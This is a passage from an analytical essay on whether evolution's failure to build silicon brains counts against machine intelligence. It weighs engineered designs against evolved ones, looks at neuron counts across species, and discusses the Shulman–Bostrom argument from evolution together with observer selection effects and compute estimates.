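A smaller circuit might have been worthwhile for signalling. A pulse takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel a metre along a nerve, while an electronic signal takes almost no time. Cochrane and colleagues put the delay between a threat becoming visible and a person's muscles responding at about 100 milliseconds, so faster wiring could have shortened it by perhaps a tenth. Elephants, with longer nerves, would have gained more. But this would favour better wiring without giving the animal a silicon brain.

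Laughlin expects diminishing returns from larger brains, and Cannell attributes the unusual size of the human brain to the exceptionally large benefits of language and culture. Few other animals seem to have had a comparable use for more intelligence. If so, a silicon brain that outperformed neurons would have been useful enough to justify the food it needed in only a few lineages, and in ours only recently.

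The answer also depends on which meaning of "best" P1 uses. Selection would very probably have favoured a finished silicon brain if silicon were best for a foraging animal, but there is much less reason to expect this if silicon were best for a data centre. Since the argument is about machines, a 30% probability that selection would have favoured such a brain seems reasonable, though it is only a guess. Combined with the illustrative 5% for the chemistry and 50% for the small steps, it would lower the ceiling on r from 2.5% to 0.75%. Someone certain that selection would have favoured a silicon brain can restore the ceiling to 2.5%, but to raise it further they would have to answer the chemists' objections.

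## How evolved designs compare with engineered ones

A sceptic who cannot answer the chemists could appeal to evolution's record instead. Evolution and engineering have both produced things that fly, pump blood, detect light and capture sunlight. If living things nearly always do these jobs better than machines, silicon may well be worse than neurons too, whatever the reason animals lack it.

### Christiano's table

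Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, compared several machines with their biological counterparts. Open Philanthropy used his comparison in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the forecast step by step. In the table, the payback period is how long a device must run to produce or store as much energy as was used to make it.

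| Machine | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Locomotion | energy use | 100 times worse |
| Light detector | performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Graphics processor | calculations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Graphics processor | energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
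| Chemical energy storage | payback period | 100 times worse |
| Solar power | efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar power | payback period | 10,000 times worse |

Christiano concluded that machines are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that the gap in manufacturing costs is another 100 to 10,000 times wider. The estimates are rough. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages roughly 170 watts. Christiano guessed from a kidney's weight that it uses half a watt, so the gap is about 340, which he rounded up to 1,000. For chemical storage, his calculation gives a gap of about 1,700, but his table lists 100.

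The manufacturing figures are weaker still. Christiano converted each machine's price to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a $3,000 processor counts as 60,000 kilowatt-hours. Most of that price pays for things other than energy, such as wages and research. For an organ, he counted only the food energy needed to grow it. He thought this might exaggerate evolution's lead by up to a factor of ten.

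In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra told Filan (2021) how she had used the comparison in her forecast. She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. An AI could transform the economy without matching a human at everything, which would reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten, but she expected human designs to be about 100 times worse than evolution's. She therefore assumed that the AI would have to be ten times as large as the brain.

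Cotra attributes the gap to time. Evolution had billions of years to work on eyes and everything else, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century. This explanation doesn't help the sceptic much, because it implies that the gap will shrink. Neurons have not changed noticeably since 2000, but by Christiano's figures, the graphics processor in the table does more than 6,000 times as many calculations per watt as a desktop chip from that year. He thinks the real improvement was nearer 1,000 times.

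The choice of tasks also favours biology. A dialysis machine has to do a kidney's job for a human body, and evolution shaped both the kidney and the body. The table doesn't compare how much cargo aircraft and birds can carry, or how fast computers and people can multiply long numbers. Engineered designs would win both comparisons by enormous factors. An AI that does physics may be more like a calculator than an artificial heart, since it doesn't need to work as a brain does.

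A more recent criticism of the forecast, from David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), is that most of the comparisons have little to do with AI algorithms. Comparing a kidney with a dialysis machine would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later, so it could hardly measure how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

This error mattered less than Cotra's assumption about algorithms, which researchers improved much faster than she expected. Mainly for that reason, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. If better algorithms are counted as extra computation, the amount available to train the largest models grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected. At the faster rate, needing ten times as much computation delays the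 forecast date by only about a year.

### Butterflies, albatrosses and aircraft

Flight is easier to compare, because researchers can calculate how far an animal or an aircraft travels on a given amount of energy. In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines. They began with a wandering albatross, a monarch butterfly and a Boeing 747, then looked for machines built to save fuel, including a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel and a model plane, the *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline.

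The comparison used two measures of flight efficiency, distance per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. The second gives heavy flyers credit for keeping more weight in the air.

| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm* | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
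| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In the 2020 version, an animal came first on both measures. With mass included, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the 747, the best of the machines. Measured by distance alone, the butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the model plane. But that measure mostly favors small size. A butterfly weighs about half a gram and a 747 hundreds of tonnes, and when mass is included, the 747 is more efficient than the butterfly.

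The scores that included mass all fell within a factor of 100 of each other. AI Impacts took this as some evidence of a natural limit that would be hard to exceed even with more effort. But in October 2022 it added the Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft that scored 37 to 80 times as high as the albatross. The butterfly still led on distance alone, by a factor of about 200.

The Zephyr's score is too high to be a fair measure of its design. An aircraft in level flight has to supply at least enough energy to overcome drag, so multiplying its score by the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²) gives the lowest ratio of lift to drag that could explain it. For the Zephyr this is about 1,100, even with a perfect motor, while the best gliders reach only about 70. AI Impacts presumably left out the energy the aircraft collects from sunlight. By this accounting, a glider that stayed up on rising air without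 using any fuel would be infinitely efficient. AI Impacts also left out the energy that albatrosses get from the wind.

In the update, one more aircraft and one decision about what counts as energy reversed the result, which shows how easily a small, informal sample can mislead someone looking for a limit. It does not show that engineers make better wings than evolution. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence, partly because neither the animals nor the machines were optimized for these measures alone. For example, neither measure accounts for speed, which is much of the reason people fly on a 747. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to extend the work to 32 problems, from jumping to detecting sound, but reports no results.

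### Leaves and solar cells

According to the forum question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, Jacob Cannell, who defends the brain's efficiency, thinks living things in general get within a factor of ten of the best possible design, not just to a local optimum. He also thinks evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. His examples are the computations inside cells, the eye and the brain.

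One critic offered photosynthesis as a counterexample. The best solar cells turn 39% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, whereas crops store only 3 to 6% of it in their tissues. Some of the loss protects the plant. In full sun, a leaf may have to shed up to 80% of the energy it absorbs to keep reactive molecules from building up and damaging its cells.

Cannell replied that the comparison measures plants' efficiency at the wrong stage. Plants first turn sunlight into ATP and a similar energy-carrying molecule, and can do this at about 28% efficiency. Making sugar from these molecules lowers the figure to about 9%, and growing and maintaining the plant uses up much of the rest. The best solar cells are only 1.4 times as efficient as plants if their electricity is compared with ATP, but about ten times as efficient if it is compared with the energy in a harvested crop.

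Neither comparison is quite fair, because a crop stores its energy and a solar cell does not. Christiano estimates that people can turn electricity into chemical fuel with an efficiency of about 40%. Fuel made this way would store about 16% of the sunlight if the electricity came from the best cells, and 8% if it came from ordinary silicon panels, which are about 20% efficient. Even 8% is better than crops. Algae may do better than land plants, and one culture reportedly converted 47% of the light it absorbed. But that figure excludes the half of sunlight that algae cannot use, it conflicts with the standard theory of photosynthesis, and even the researchers who measured it put the practical limit at 18% of all sunlight.

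Plants recoup the energy used to build them much faster than solar farms do. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. Christiano calculates that a solar farm takes about 4,000 days to recoup its energy, though this again assumes that its whole price was spent on energy. Plants also copy themselves, using little more than air, water and dissolved minerals.

Solar panels are about as close as any technology comes to a direct test of P1, because they also use silicon. Plants have had hundreds of millions of years to improve their leaves under strong selection for capturing energy, and many grasses even deposit silica in their leaves. Silicon panels are still more efficient than leaves at capturing sunlight, so it would have been wrong to argue, before the first panel was built, that plants would already be using silicon if it were the most efficient material. The argument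 would have held for the best way for a seedling to capture sunlight, because a seedling can't manufacture a panel.

Cannell's claim is ambiguous in a similar way. Another critic pointed out that animals get their energy from chemical reactions, although nuclear fusion releases vastly more from the same mass. A defender can reply that fusion is probably impossible for a machine the size of a cell that assembles itself from common elements. That is reasonable, but it changes "the best that is possible" into "the best that cells can build", which is no reason to expect engineers to do worse with materials that cells cannot make. Pareto optimality is no reason either, because a leaf could be impossible to improve without some sacrifice and still be far less efficient than a solar panel that makes the sacrifice.

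### How close bird wings come to the best shape

A fairer test of evolution would use a trait that living things can easily vary, so that chemical limits could not explain a poor design. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, did this with the outlines of birds' wings. They measured 1,139 wings from 36 of the 41 orders of living birds and used them to generate a grid of 506 possible shapes, some more extreme than any real wing. They discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves and calculated how well the others should perform. They checked where real birds fell on the grid only after calculating performance, so they did not have to assume that any bird had a good wing.

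The University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* quotes the lead author, Benton Walters, as concluding that for many birds "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight." Many songbirds fell short on every measure and combination of measures. Albatrosses and other birds that soar over the sea did surprisingly badly. Long, thin wings reduce the energy needed to travel, but the wings of these birds were on average only about 65% similar to the best shape for this. Hummingbirds' wings were close to the best shape for combining tight turns with sudden changes of direction. The wings of birds that catch insects in the air were more than 90% similar to the best shape for their way of flying, and penguins, which "fly" under water, also did well.

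An adaptationist could reply that the albatross is better designed than this suggests. Longer wings would make it harder to take off and land, as Walters and colleagues themselves suggest, and an albatross has to land to breed. They also tested only the flat outline of a fully spread wing, not body size or wing movement, so a bird with a poor outline might still fly very well. However, insects show a similar pattern. *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* (2025) reports that the forewings of bees, wasps and ants cluster around shapes with middling flight efficiency.

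If the albatross's wing is a compromise, that counts against P1. Longer, thinner wings than the albatross's can be better for flying long distances on little energy. Competition gliders have such wings, which are practical for them because they take off behind a tow plane and never have to nest. An animal can lack the best design for a task even when its genes could easily produce something closer to it, because the animal also has other tasks.

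### What each side does well

Evolved designs usually use less energy than engineered ones, and their advantage is larger in construction. Growing a kidney takes about as much food energy as a light meal provides. Bodies also build smaller working parts than engineers can. The smallest flying insect is about 0.15 millimetres long, while the smallest drone Christiano found was 40 millimetres across. A 4-kilogram human arm can lift 20 kilograms, while a typical industrial robot arm weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5.

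Engineered designs tend to outperform evolved ones when people want a lot of output and can pay for it. A crane lifts far more than any animal, and an airliner flies faster than any bird and carries hundreds of passengers. These machines burn fuel at rates no animal could sustain, and depend on materials no organism makes, such as structural aluminium and turbine alloys. Like wheels, they also rely on surroundings people have built for them.

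There are exceptions, and the comparisons are too few and too informal to give a reliable average. Solar panels are more efficient than leaves, even though efficiency is supposed to be evolution's strength. Silicon's record is mixed. In Christiano's table, silicon solar panels do better than their biological counterparts for the energy they receive, while silicon camera sensors and processors do worse. On a cautious reading, these comparisons suggest that thinking machines would use more energy than brains and be much more expensive to build. There is no similar reason to expect a limit on how well they can think.

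### Kelly's opposite: Kokotajlo on birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence either way about how far off human-level AI is, although people often cite them to argue that it must be a long way off. He argues that human brains would look just as they do even if a very simple artificial network, ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long, were enough for human-level AI.

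A complicated, efficient brain is about equally likely to evolve whether or not a simple machine could be generally intelligent, so by Bayes' rule, finding one leaves the odds that a simple machine would work almost unchanged. Food and childbirth would limit brain size in either case, so selection would favour clever ways of getting the same abilities from a smaller brain. A childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill a child, so selection would also favour instincts that reduce the need to learn. Evolution tested millions of individuals over millions of generations, and could accumulate complicated improvements. Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability, and may instead keep people interested in food, sex and children.

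Kokotajlo compares this with scepticism about flying machines in the late 19th century. A sceptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring for miles without a wingbeat. Aircraft succeeded without flapping or feathers, and with much worse energy efficiency. Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle had been engines too weak for their weight. He then had a research assistant collect data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He thinks the Wright brothers' experiments decided who would fly first but had little effect on the decade in which it happened.

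He calls this only weak evidence about AI. It is a single case, and nuclear fusion suggests the opposite. Physicists have known for decades that fusion depends on temperature, pressure and confinement, and that it works in stars, but they have not yet built a commercial power station. Flight may also be an unusually easy problem, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once.

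It is also much easier to identify the crucial variable in hindsight. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big. The scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, gets the Moon's size wrong by a factor of ten, and predicts space travel in 2052. Yudkowsky objects to forecasts based on the brain for a similar reason. Cars do not contract leg muscles and planes do not flap, so he sees no reason for the first human-level AI to need about as much computation as a brain. This counts against using the brain's size as a milestone, but it supports Kokotajlo's main point that machines need not share the brain's other properties.

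More power makes a problem easier but doesn't solve every part of it. Kokotajlo illustrated brute force by suggesting that with engines 100 times as powerful, people could have flown a crude craft with rotors on top and most of its weight hanging below. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable, so someone would still have had to work out how to stabilise it.

Kokotajlo wrote that a better sceptical argument would name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers will not achieve it soon after they have enough computation. Energy efficiency is a poor candidate because a power station can supply the extra energy. The ability to learn from little data is a better candidate. A machine can practise answering phone calls millions of times, but nobody can run a million companies for practice, and the world might change before a slow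 learner had enough experience. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds.

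## What brains show about scaling computation

Brains are relevant to the claim that more computation is not enough, because that claim concerns the amount of computation rather than the material that does it. Nervous systems vary enormously in how much computation they do. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, a honeybee just under a million, and a person tens of billions. But evolution never made a transistor, so the history of life can't show directly what happens when people build ever larger computers.

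The closest animal equivalent to scaling is growing more neurons of the same kind, connecting them in much the same way, and learning for longer.

### Counting neurons

For years, neuroscientists said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found no clear study behind that figure. Researchers usually counted cells under a microscope in small samples and scaled up, which is difficult for a whole brain because cells are packed much more densely in some regions than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel avoided this problem by dissolving brains into a soup. In Scientific American, she traces the idea to researchers in the 1970s who proposed calculating a brain's cell count from its total DNA.

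In her method, researchers grind up pieces of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. A dye that sticks to DNA makes the nuclei glow. The researchers stir the liquid until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a few tiny drops and scale the count up to the total volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what fraction of the cells are neurons.

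With this method, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted an average of 86 billion neurons in a human brain. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and language. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement and contributes to thought.

These numbers are uncertain. The 86 billion figure is an average from four men, and Goriely calculates that such a small sample is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody has convincingly explained the difference. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. So only large differences between species are reliable.

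### A scaled-up primate brain

In most groups of mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, so the number of neurons grows much more slowly than the brain. Primate neurons stay nearly the same size. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) give formulas for both patterns in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. Doubling brain weight adds about 90% more cortical neurons in primates, but only about 50% in whales and hoofed mammals. If the formula for whales and hoofed mammals held at any size, a cow-like animal would need a brain of about 48 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a person.

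Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argues that human brains follow the same scaling rules as those of other primates and stand out mainly because they have more neurons. The match is approximate. The primate formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human weight, about 50% more than she and her colleagues counted.

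Researchers also disagree about whether every part of the brain grew in proportion. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is important for planning and abstract thought. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) reports that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (by far the largest part of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But those percentages come from the early 20th-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. A later study directed by Herculano-Houzel found that the prefrontal region has the same share of neurons and volume in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The result depends partly on where anatomists draw the region's boundary.

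Fossil skulls show that this growth was fast by evolutionary standards. Three million years ago, our relatives' brains were around 450 cubic centimetres, not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus* later had about 900, and people today have about 1,350. *A Brain for Speech* (2018) describes the growth as gradual and only partly due to larger bodies. By the primate formula, a brain three times as heavy has about 2.8 times as many cortical neurons.

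Skulls do not preserve neurons or their connections, so this last step is an inference. Herculano-Houzel has made a bolder one, partly from an estimated neuron count, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) rejects this and argues that such estimates are a poor guide to the minds of extinct animals. Such inferences are safer for early humans because their closest living relatives are also primates, but they still leave out any changes in wiring.

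### Elephants, whales and crows

An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a human's. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, also about three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk with no bones or joints takes many neurons. The cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons, 5.6 billion. A chimpanzee's cortex has an estimated 6 to 8 billion.

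The total number of neurons is therefore a bad measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed adding the neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum together, but elephants have three times as many as we do by that measure. She now emphasises the cortex alone. A sceptic could say she chose the measure to fit the answer, but she had predicted before the count that an elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than a human's.

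Whales may be a more serious problem. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used microscope samples from ten long-finned pilot whales to estimate that these whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice as many as people. If this is right, even the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans are cleverer. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such estimates are far too high. They ground up half the brain of a minke whale and calculated that its whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the 12.8 billion estimated in an earlier microscope study. They predict that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion.

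They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, because the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a small random sample makes an estimate less precise without making it too high on average, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. One of the methods is probably consistently wrong. Microscope users may have mistaken other cells for neurons, or the NeuN antibody may fail to label many whale neurons. The two methods give fairly similar counts of the other cells in a minke's cortex, but this doesn't settle the matter, because 10 billion overlooked neurons would hardly be noticeable among 133 billion other cells. The new count also comes from a single whale.

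Even a correct count would not account for differences between neurons. A minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer places to receive signals than a giraffe's, so each one may compute less.

Crows and their relatives show that a small brain can do a lot. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) compares ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, with great apes, whose brains are more than 25 times as heavy. Part of the explanation is that birds have small, tightly packed neurons. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same size, according to *Bird brains* (2016), and more of them are in the forebrain. This supports judging a brain's capacity by its neuron count instead of its weight. But a raven has a little over a billion neurons in the part of the forebrain that corresponds to our cortex, and a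 chimpanzee has several times as many. If ravens do as well as apes on many tasks, organisation must matter too. Ravens' forebrain neurons are grouped in clusters instead of the layers found in mammals, although *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) notes that some of the circuits are similar to those of mammals.

### What language and culture add

Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours, and people 50,000 years ago had brains like those of people today, yet nobody then could do algebra. The difference since then comes mostly from what people learned from each other. An animal learns mainly from its own experience and a few companions, while a child who can talk, and later read, also learns from millions of people who are dead or far away.

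Human intelligence is partly an achievement of societies, which no one could get by enlarging a single brain. But culture also supplies data, and adding data is part of scaling. AI developers can start with what people have already written down. Culture is not enough without a suitable brain, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk.

Once a good brain design existed, a few-fold increase in size went along with a very large increase in ability. This required no new material and probably no completely new type of brain. It counts against the view that more computation never brings new abilities. But it is a single case, and upright walking, long childhoods and language developed as well, so nobody can say how much of the increase in ability came from size.

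A sceptic can fairly conclude that scaling works only if the design is suited to it. Elephants have 257 billion neurons but can't do algebra, and the primate design evolved through hundreds of millions of years of selection. Evidence from brains doesn't show whether current AI methods are more like a primate's cortex or an elephant's cerebellum.

### The argument that evolution shows AI is feasible

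Some people draw the opposite lesson to P1 from evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that since evolution produced intelligence several times without understanding, engineers should have "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects proved was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a similar argument. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out its steps roughly as follows.

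- E1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- E2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
- E3. If it is non-hard for evolution, producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- E4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
- Conclusion: engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

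Shulman and Bostrom accept E1 and are willing to grant E4. E3 needs support from outside evolution, such as evidence that researchers are good at finding new methods. Anyone optimistic enough about researchers would not need the argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

A second version replaces E3 and E4 with a claim about computing power. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps the best and repeats. If computers become fast enough to match all the selection in our ancestry, such a program should eventually produce something as intelligent as we are. This version also relies on E2.

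The objection to E2 is based on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers get observed. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is certain either way leaves the odds unchanged, so our existence seems to give no information about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

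### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about this use of Bayes' rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number of 10 or lower is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing your room number brings the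 odds back to even.

The self-sampling assumption supports the objection if the group contains only evolved intelligent beings, because all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved. The objection fails under the self-indication assumption, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers. If you started with even odds, easy evolution would become about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the extreme alternative, and hardly any evidence from biology could change your mind. Many people find it suspicious to learn so much about biology without studying any animals. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if there was any chance of that to begin with.

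### Evidence from other animals and from timing

Other clever animals provide evidence that does not depend on the self-indication assumption, because observers need intelligence to have evolved in their own ancestry but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago and the one with elephants about 100 million, and both groups became clever separately from us. Going from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

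This evidence does not cover the whole route to human intelligence. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which might have been very hard to evolve, and it may have had some less obvious feature that made intelligent descendants possible. All these lineages also evolved on the same planet, so they shared any unusually favourable conditions there. Octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess and be useless for everything else. The last part of the route, from a crow's abilities to ours, happened only once, but humans may have prevented a repeat by taking over the niche that would have favoured it.

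Timing gives some information about the number of lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom put the total time for which Earth can support life at about 5.5 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, so about 4.4 billion have passed. Suppose intelligence required n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet lasts. The probability of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the rare planets where intelligence appears within 5.5 billion years, the fraction where it appears as early as it did here is

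(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

| Number of very unlikely steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

The record fits a handful of such steps, but not dozens. On lucky planets, the steps tend to be spread out, with gaps of around a billion years if there were about five. The roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees could include the last such step, but are very unlikely to include two. This fits the idea that human brains are mostly enlarged primate brains.

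However, we can't tell from the model how unlikely each step was. A step that normally takes 100 billion years looks the same as one that takes 10 billion, because both have to happen quickly on any planet with observers. The model also can't be used to detect dead ends. If most planets soon evolve a nervous system that can't be scaled up and that prevents better types from evolving, intelligence could be rare without leaving any sign in the timing. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, but they can abandon a design and start again.

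The astrophysicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Nothing obvious connects the time evolution normally needs to produce intelligence with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar. If evolution normally needed much less time, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it normally needs far longer than a planet has, and that we were lucky. Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary record still raises the probability that human-level AI is feasible, but doesn't rule out that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

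### How much computation it would take to replay evolution

The genetic-algorithm version of the argument needs an estimate of how much computing evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

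Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time, equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The computation needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 calculations a second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides each neuron into many parts takes up to 10¹⁰. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only about one calculation a second for each neuron.

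Shulman and Bostrom give the total as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, though the lower figure should be 10³⁴ based on their inputs. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would have multiplied computing power by about 10¹⁵, enough to reach only the bottom of their published range.

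Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy used a similar estimate, based on worms. She assumed that, over 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²¹ tiny animals were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 calculations a second, for a total of 10⁴¹ calculations. Performing 10³⁴ calculations a second for a year comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹, so the two estimates nearly agree at the low end. Cotra thought there was only a 10% chance that training a transformative AI would take this much computation.

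Critics have since objected that neurons do nothing useful without a world to respond to. A program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board, and a replay of evolution would have to simulate food, predators and weather. This might take little extra computing power or a great deal. Giving the simulated world as much computing power as Cotra's animals would only double the total, and would provide about 2 × 10¹² calculations a second, roughly what a good graphics card can do, for every patch of the Earth's surface 10 metres square. But if every worm needed its own detailed world, with 10¹¹ calculations a second, those worlds would need ten million times as much computing power as the worms.

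Other considerations reduce the estimate. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer could test designs directly for reasoning in a simple artificial world and avoid changes that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵ for all anyone knows. But if intelligence was a fluke, the engineer might have to replay evolution on countless planets before it appeared.

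The estimates are too uncertain to support a forecast. They are most useful as a rough upper limit for people who already think evolution did not need extraordinary luck. They have little bearing on AI systems that learn by other methods.

### Why success and absence are different evidence

A person can consistently accept that evolution's success makes AI more plausible and still reject P1. In the first argument, evolution is a clumsy process whose results engineers might match, while in P1 it is thorough enough to have found silicon if silicon were best. The two are hard to combine, because the more thorough evolution is, the less its success suggests that the problem was easy. Someone could say that evolution is thorough at rearranging proteins but unable to produce electronics, but that would mean giving up P1. A person could also consistently reject both arguments by holding that brains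 were a fluke and that cells could never have made chips.

A success proves that something is possible, however unlikely it was. The existence of human brains therefore reduces the probability that general intelligence is physically impossible to zero, and no selection effect can change that. An absence only multiplies the odds by 1 − r. Even if r were at its illustrative ceiling of 0.75%, a probability of 50% would fall to 49.8%.

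Brains prove that neurons can produce general intelligence, but optimists can overstate what follows from this. Extending the conclusion to chips requires assuming that chips can do whatever in a neuron matters for intelligence, which Roli and colleagues, among others, deny. The selection effect still prevents anyone from inferring directly that intelligence was easy to evolve.

A similar effect makes it harder to draw conclusions from the absence of silicon minds. If silicon thinkers had taken over the Earth 100 million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so humans would find no silicon predecessors on Earth even if such minds were common on other planets. Under the self-sampling assumption, the absence still provides some evidence if silicon minds are counted in the same group as humans, because it would be surprising to find yourself made of carbon in a universe full of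 them.

This problem doesn't apply to simpler silicon parts. A worm with a silicon light sensor would not have stopped humans from evolving, so no selection effect would keep us from seeing one. Biologists have found no such part, even though one could be useful whether or not silicon is good for thinking. This suggests that the obstacle is what cells can make or reach by small steps, which is a reason to think r is low.

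## Whether a second-best route can still succeed

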